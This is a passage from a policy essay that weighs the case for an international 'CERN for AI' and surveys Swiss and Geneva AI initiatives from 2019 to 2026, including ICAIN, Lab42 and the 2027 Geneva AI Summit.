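The objection about cost looks strongest in light of what companies spend. In January 2025 Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, and OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced a $100 billion data centre venture. The Centre for Future Generations replied that the richest player does not always win, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had succeeded with relatively few resources. The Centre weakened this argument in its later submission on RAISE, where it noted that DeepSeek had still needed billion-dollar investments in infrastructure.

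A better reply is that a public laboratory can do different research. Juijn and colleagues recommended funding neglected approaches, such as building systems with mathematical limits on their behaviour, rather than trying to beat American companies at their own methods. If these approaches failed, the laboratory could rent out its chips. But they also expected any approach that worked to need a great deal of compute eventually, so this plan may only delay the expense.

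Good researchers are expensive too, and Google DeepMind was offering some of them millions of dollars in equity. The European plan allows an average of €500,000 a year for each of 3,000 staff. Juijn and colleagues also expected access to compute to attract people, because many academics had left universities to get it. Chatham House was less confident, because it thought a public laboratory would probably not have the most capable systems and some researchers would rather work with those. But the British and American AI safety institutes hired well-known researchers, so a public mission evidently appeals to some.

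Agreeing on a treaty could also take too long. Four years passed between the UNESCO resolution of 1950 and the date CERN's convention came into force, which is a very long time in AI. The Centre for Future Generations would avoid a new treaty by using a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership already available under EU law. Construction could also be quicker, since Chatham House notes that a data centre, unlike a collider, can grow unit by unit. None of this solves the legal problem for a hub open to every state, which could hardly be set up under EU law. Such a hub might do better to copy CERN's cheap provisional body of 1952.

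Chatham House also thought it harder to found an international body now than after the Second World War, because most leading AI companies are in the United States and China. The European plan leaves both countries out, while MAGIC could not enforce its ban without them. Fischer and Wenger's hope that experts can cooperate where governments cannot has some support. Maas and Villalobos cite research by von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese specialists readily work together on technical standards for AI, while governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. However, agreeing on technical standards is a much smaller commitment than sharing a laboratory.

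By 2020, critics of the CERN label had pointed out that AI has no single instrument like a collider. Juijn and colleagues partly accepted this. Their plan allows up to five computing sites, each with about 40,000 Nvidia chips, which they thought enough to train a model as large as those the leading companies were then developing. They still wanted all the researchers in one place, though Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that this was not necessary for their own proposal. The argument for gathering researchers together rests on the example of Silicon Valley, where people and ideas move easily between employers.

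AI safety may also lack a single goal. Kaushik and Korda, critics whom Maas and Villalobos quote, pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one, while safety researchers disagree about what they are trying to achieve. This disagreement is a serious problem for a crash programme, but it matters less for basic research, where it is a good reason to fund several approaches.

### Would it make AI safer?

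A public laboratory that builds powerful AI could become another competitor in the race that worried Fischer and Wenger. The European plan carries this risk because its laboratory is meant to eventually be able to advance the world's most capable systems. The Centre for Future Generations hoped that strict safety rules at the laboratory would set an example and start a "race to the top". But it proposed basing them on rules that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written for themselves, so the example would add something only if the laboratory kept to its rules when they worked against its interests.

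*Taking control* (2023), which also calls for MAGIC, offers a more complete answer by proposing a worldwide cap on compute, so that there would be nobody to race against. The plan then depends entirely on the cap. Chatham House describes a more modest option, a laboratory that does safety research and builds no AI systems of its own.

Even safety research can have dangerous results. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine a method that gets the same abilities out of a smaller, easier-to-control model. If the laboratory published it, anyone could apply it to the largest models and make them far more powerful.

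Openness has become harder to defend since Fischer and Wenger praised it in 2019. In 2023, Ho and colleagues reported that existing AI systems could invent dangerous chemicals, and warned that AI could also produce cyberweapons that search software for weaknesses. In 2024, Juijn and colleagues thought that the models of the time were probably safe to release, but that some later ones might not be. A released model is also hard to withdraw, and people who download it can try to remove its safeguards.

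This is an argument against releasing every model, but a hub could still publish most of its papers. The Centre for Future Generations proposed releasing models freely at first, licensing riskier ones to approved firms, and keeping the most dangerous in-house, with customers using them only over a network. Its plan gives a board of friendly governments the final say on such rules. Rival powers in the same hub would find it much harder to agree on which models to restrict and how.

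Ho and colleagues also worried about drawing safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how the systems are made. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that the companies might then do less safety research. Both papers suggest letting researchers hold posts at both a company and the public laboratory. This would keep them informed, but researchers on a company's payroll are not fully independent of it, and independence is one of the main reasons to have a public laboratory. Ho and several co-authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which have an interest in keeping safety researchers. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that only about 2% of the AI industry's research spending goes to safety. If that is roughly right, a large public programme could add much more safety research than it took away from the companies.

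Getting access to the companies' models may be harder than recruiting researchers. Outsiders who can study a model closely may also be able to copy it, and the models are among the companies' most valuable assets. Ho and colleagues reply that much of the work does not need full access. Testers can query a model remotely, and researchers studying models' inner workings can often use older ones. Chatham House doubted that the companies' voluntary promises of access would mean much without legal requirements. A hub could not impose such requirements itself, so it would depend on the companies' home governments.

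MAGIC raises the most serious worry about power, because one institution would control the most advanced AI. Hausenloy and colleagues would share the benefits among all members but let only a selected group do the most advanced research. Most members would depend on a laboratory they could not inspect. Maas and Villalobos also report Howard's more general objection that central control of frontier AI would favour the companies already in the lead and anyone willing to steal their models.

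A less ambitious laboratory could fall under the influence of the companies whose chips and models it needs. Chatham House sees CERN's council, where each state has one vote, as a possible safeguard. A similar council might limit companies' influence, but the most powerful states would be hard to persuade. The United States and China are unlikely to give a small state such as Estonia an equal say over a technology they consider vital to their security.

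## Swiss and Geneva initiatives, 2019–2026

The first Swiss plan to cite the neutral hub proposal was for a different kind of institution. Seven months after the proposal appeared, Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn (2019) urged Switzerland to support a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations. They wrote their paper, *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, for foraus, a Swiss foreign policy think tank. They cited Fischer and Wenger's paper as a call for a global AI laboratory and thanked Fischer for her comments. Kohler had also worked as a research assistant at Wenger's centre.

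### A panel to assess research

The foraus plan took as its model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review published research and report to governments. An "IPCC for AI" would have three working groups. One would track and forecast what AI can do, another would study its effects on society, and the third would review which policies work. Governments would nominate the scientists. Any country could join, and each member country would have one vote. Decisions would need a qualified majority, because Kohler and colleagues thought the IPCC's consensus rule had led it to play down extreme risks.

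The panel would not do its own research. Kohler and colleagues feared that a body open to every country would be too slow and too political to do research well, and that directing research centrally would discourage newer ideas. The same objection applies to the neutral hub, but less strongly to the small coalition that was to start it, since CERN works with 25 members.

Kohler and colleagues still suggested exploring a separate, leaner research organisation within the UN, which would also act as a helpdesk for governments with little expertise. They wanted Switzerland to encourage the UN to set it up in Geneva. They argued that AI affects the work of many UN agencies, that Geneva has more of the relevant ones than any other city, and that even small and developing countries have diplomats there. They admitted that Geneva is expensive and that the UN already has many institutions in rich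 countries.

They also warned that others were moving faster. UN bodies had put AI research centres in The Hague and Ljubljana, and Canada had announced a centre in Montréal to support the Global Partnership on AI, a French and Canadian project that foraus hoped to bring to Geneva. The first foraus recommendation was a federal AI strategy. Six years later, Switzerland still lacked one, according to the *AI Action Plan for Switzerland* (2025), which the association digitalswitzerland prepared with the federal communications office and the consultancy Accenture. The UN did create a scientific panel on AI in 2025 that, like the one foraus wanted, assesses existing research.

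### The Open Quantum Institute and Lab42

Geneva got a new scientific institute in these years, the Open Quantum Institute, but it focuses on quantum computing rather than AI. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) developed the idea. GESDA is a foundation that Swiss and Geneva authorities set up in 2019 to prepare diplomacy for coming scientific advances. In October 2023 the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, announced that CERN would host the institute.

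Quantum computers use quantum effects to do certain calculations that ordinary computers cannot do in a reasonable time. The Swiss Mission to the UN in Geneva set out the official case for the institute in *The Open Quantum Institute in Geneva* (2023), arguing that work on climate, food security and epidemics depends on computer models. The institute would give everyone access to quantum computers, including the international organisations in Geneva.

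The same reasons could have justified an institute for AI, but timing probably helped quantum computing. In 2023 quantum computers were still largely experimental, so it was possible to arrange shared access before companies had built large businesses on them. CERN's founders had likewise chosen a field at some distance from commercial and military interests, though quantum computing is closer to those interests, since a large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. The institute also needed no new treaty or campus because CERN hosted it.

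In July 2022, the neuroscientist Pascal Kaufmann founded Lab42, a Davos laboratory that called itself neutral, to work on AI with human-level intelligence. Fischer and Wenger had meant neutrality between states, whereas the mayor of Davos, in Swissinfo's *A ‘neutral’ hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps*, used the word for research that belongs to neither a company nor a government.

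Lab42 was far smaller than any version of the hub. It had about a dozen researchers and relied on donations from Swiss cantons, the municipality of Davos, two banks, a manufacturer and some private backers. Kaufmann would not name the private backers, which is awkward for a laboratory that promises independence. Lab42 looked for talent through online contests, whose winners received cash and an invitation to Davos. About 100 scientists and partners had visited by early 2023, but Kaufmann thought a real breakthrough would take hundreds of thousands of scientists working together.

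The contests used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles meant to test intelligence in algorithms. The best AI tools could then solve about 20% of them, and Kaufmann expected progress to come from understanding the brain rather than from the "brute force" methods of American and Chinese companies. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model, which was not based on a theory of the brain, scored over 75%. Lab42 did basic research on a neglected approach, as Fischer and Wenger had wanted their hub to do, but the companies it hoped to beat progressed faster.

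In the same Swissinfo article, Fischer said she still considered Switzerland a credible host for international AI research and governance, for much the same reasons as in 2019. But she also said that growing global competition had made cooperation on AI harder, and pointed to the new American export controls. She and Wenger had presented the hub in 2019 as a remedy for rivalry, which by 2023 had become an obstacle to any such project.

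### ICAIN, a network for sharing compute

ICAIN, the International Computation and AI Network, is the closest thing Switzerland has built to the neutral hub. The foreign ministry, ETH Zurich and EPFL launched it with international partners at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. ETH Zurich (2024) named the other founders as the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, Finland's IT centre for science (CSC), Data Science Africa and ELLIS, the machine learning network whose members had objected to the CERN label.

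According to RegHorizon's profile of Katharina Frey, the Swiss diplomat who led ICAIN's early development, the network grew out of the "Swiss Call for Trust & Transparency in AI", which Frey started with ETH Zurich. Fischer and Wenger also worked at ETH Zurich, but this does not show that their paper led to ICAIN.

At ICAIN's launch, Alexandre Fasel, state secretary at the foreign ministry, said that private companies in a few regions held most of the means to develop generative AI, so they were likely to build what they could sell quickly, at prices people in poor countries could not afford. ICAIN would therefore let researchers propose their own projects and give them only the resources they could not get elsewhere. In return, the researchers would have to make their results public and be open about their models and training data.

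The network can offer time on two of the world's most powerful supercomputers, Alps in Switzerland and LUMI in Finland. CSC's *The International Computation and AI Network* lists the network's first projects as better weather prediction for African farmers, smartphone tools that detect plant diseases early, and AI models for humanitarian work. Data Science Africa, which connects and trains data scientists across the continent, leads a pilot on making agriculture more resilient to climate change. Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice-president for research, hoped that farmers elsewhere could use the results too, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024).

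#### How far ICAIN resembles the hub

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, notes that ICAIN has been described as a "CERN for AI". Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025), an account of a session in July 2025, attributes the comparison to Mary-Anne Hartley, a professor who leads ICAIN's health and humanitarian work. She meant a way to share computing power, data and talent, and stressed that the network was decentralised. Her comparison did not include CERN's treaty, member states or common site. ICAIN was founded by one government ministry and a group of research organisations.

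Of the hub's four functions, training is the one ICAIN comes closest to fulfilling. Education is one of its three fields of work, and researchers at ETH Zurich planned a card game with Data Science Africa to teach computational thinking. This still falls far short of the student places that Fischer and Wenger had in mind.

ICAIN does little basic research, since its projects mostly apply AI to problems in farming, health and humanitarian aid. The rule about open models and training data lets outsiders look for faults, and CSC mentions safety among the network's aims. However, none of the three pilots studies the safety of advanced AI. Advising the bodies that write AI rules is not a main part of ICAIN's work either, although the foreign ministry counts the network towards its goals for AI governance.

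ICAIN is strongest at developing applications for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals with local experts, which was only a secondary aim of the hub. It also gives poorer countries an alternative to a few foreign companies, though a researcher in Kenya who uses Alps still depends on a foreign supercomputing centre. By contrast, the hub's member states would have had a say in how it was run.

#### Money and status

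The launch announcement gave no budget. ETH Zurich said the partners would secure the financing and draft the governance rules during 2024, and that the organisation should be in place by 2025. They invited companies, foundations and research institutes to contribute money, computing power or expertise. At a session in July 2025, Bernard Maissen, the head of the federal communications office, was still talking about ICAIN's "institutionalization" and looking for partners. Hartley said at the same session that it was hard to compete with well-funded private projects.

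By then ICAIN had partnered with AI Singapore, which planned to adapt a Swiss language model for Southeast Asia. The ITU report calls Frey the network's "future" executive director, while the World Economic Forum's *Katharina Frey* lists her in that post at ETH Zurich. In June 2026 she also spoke for the foreign ministry as its senior adviser on AI, so the network remains close to the ministry that helped to start it, although Fischer and Wenger had wanted an autonomous organisation.

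The official description has also changed. In 2024 the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs emphasised global inequality and the needs of researchers in developing countries. Its *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes "trusted, sovereign" AI and lists governments first among those who could build systems "on their own terms". The two aims are compatible, since poor countries also want control over their AI. In December 2026 Indian and Swiss participants at a roundtable in Bengaluru discussed collaborating on public AI infrastructure, according to IANS's *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure* (2026).

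Most of Switzerland's own basic research on large models happens in a national programme. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* describes this programme as an open research effort that started in December 2023 with more than 10 million hours of computing on AI chips and has 20 million francs from the federal institutes of technology. Its researchers built Apertus, a language model trained on more than 1,000 languages. They documented every step so that others could repeat the work, which is more than most companies do when they release models.

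Ten million chip-hours is a modest amount, however, about what 1,100 chips deliver in a year. The 200,000-chip European laboratory that Juijn and colleagues proposed would deliver as much in about two days.

### Outside the European plan

Switzerland hosts CERN but could be left out of a European CERN for AI. After von der Leyen referred to CERN in Paris in February 2025, a Commission spokeswoman said that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*.

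The Swiss communications ministry said there were no concrete discussions about taking part or hosting a facility, although it was "generally open to such collaborations". The minister, Albert Rösti, had offered at the Paris summit to host a later summit in Switzerland. Ricardo Chavarriaga, who heads the Swiss office of CAIRNE, wanted Switzerland to be more active and argued that cooperation would secure its access to chips, European computing centres and a larger market.

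Andrea Rizzoli, director of an AI institute in Lugano, thought that politics would decide the matter regardless of the quality of Swiss research. The EU already excluded non-members from some projects in strategic fields such as cybersecurity. But Swiss universities had regained access to EU research programmes in January 2025. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations believed that Switzerland still had a chance because the Commission had not settled the locations.

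In 2019, Switzerland's position outside the EU was one of the arguments for putting the hub there. That position could still help a global hub, but it is a handicap for a European one, and only the European plan has funding.

### Geneva as a meeting place

The Swiss government has put more visible effort into bringing people to Geneva to discuss AI. In July 2025 it announced 269 million francs to strengthen the city's role in international cooperation generally, as Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025) records. A year later Geneva hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

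No CERN for AI has attracted nearly such broad participation. But talks commit a government to much less than joint research does, and even these had gaps in participation. Emrys Schoemaker, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute who attended several of that week's events, thought they had left industry and citizens "outside the room" (Geneva Graduate Institute, 2026).

At the Dialogue, Rösti spoke for some forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year. He called for AI firmly rooted in human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance. These positions are reasonable for a democracy, but governments that practise such surveillance will not regard them as neutral.

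The next large meeting is the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, the fifth in a series of government summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The Swiss Federal Council first stated its intention to host the summit in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), and President Guy Parmelin confirmed the choice of Geneva in New Delhi in February 2026. Swiss officials told ThePrint that they had picked the name to reflect inclusivity and neutrality (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*).

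In August 2026 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, made Fabiola Gianotti its delegate for the 2027 Geneva AI summit. Gianotti ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, so she has experience of holding an international laboratory together and of its break with Russia. Her task is to shape the summit and attract important participants. The Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names two priorities, AI that brings prosperity to all and AI that people can trust. It puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs, roughly an eighth of Switzerland's annual contribution to CERN.

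That sum probably won't pay for a laboratory. But the Federal Council wants the summit to produce lasting partnerships and initiatives, which could still include a shared research project. Thomas Schneider, the ambassador who handles much of Switzerland's AI diplomacy, seems to have something less ambitious in mind. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, he listed the many existing forums and academic networks and promised to try to bring them together.

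GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) collected views from Swiss experts through a roundtable of 42 people and 52 substantive written submissions. Contributors wanted the summit to produce things people could use afterwards, such as audit templates, training materials and open multilingual models, rather than only another declaration. Some proposed a permanent platform in Geneva. The report's fifteen recommendations include compute access for poorer countries and a way to follow up on the summit's results, but no joint research laboratory.

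### The dispute over neutrality

Swiss experts in the same consultation disagreed about what their country has to offer. Participants at the roundtable on 1 April 2026 repeatedly called neutrality and credibility core assets. In written submissions, many contributors agreed, but some argued that "structural credibility" describes the Swiss advantage better. They meant trust earned through durable institutions, such as the central bank, the financial regulator and the federal system, rather than through a diplomatic posture. The regulator is a questionable example, because Credit Suisse recently collapsed under its supervision. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace did not conduct a representative survey, so the number of people on each side is weak evidence of how common each view is.

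The argument for structural credibility is that other governments can dispute a country's neutrality at any time, but they can check its institutions for themselves. Russia stopped accepting Switzerland as neutral after Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions in 2022, though Swiss courts and universities became no less reliable.

For an AI hub, though, the two qualities serve different purposes. Good institutions reassure members that the host will look after their money and data, but they give a Chinese researcher no assurance that she will still have access after the next round of American export controls. One submission came close to making this point when it urged Switzerland to engage China actively, arguing that neutral convening is credible only if it involves both China and the United States.

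Defenders of neutrality think the tensions make it more valuable. In Swissinfo's *Global call for active neutrality launched from Geneva*, Nicolas Ramseier, president of the Geneva Centre for Neutrality, argued that demand for neutral and secure places, physical and digital, grows with mistrust. His centre was behind a meeting of 90 experts from 27 countries that called for a UN declaration on neutrality in the digital world by 2030. Ramseier wants neutral states to work actively to prevent conflict and the militarisation of AI.

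He also conceded that neutrality is becoming harder to get others to accept, and that Switzerland has faced particular criticism. Both observations can be true, because governments may want a neutral meeting place and still distrust every country that offers one. A summit can work despite much of that distrust because delegates go home after two days, but a hub would need governments to keep researchers, money and perhaps chips in Switzerland for years.
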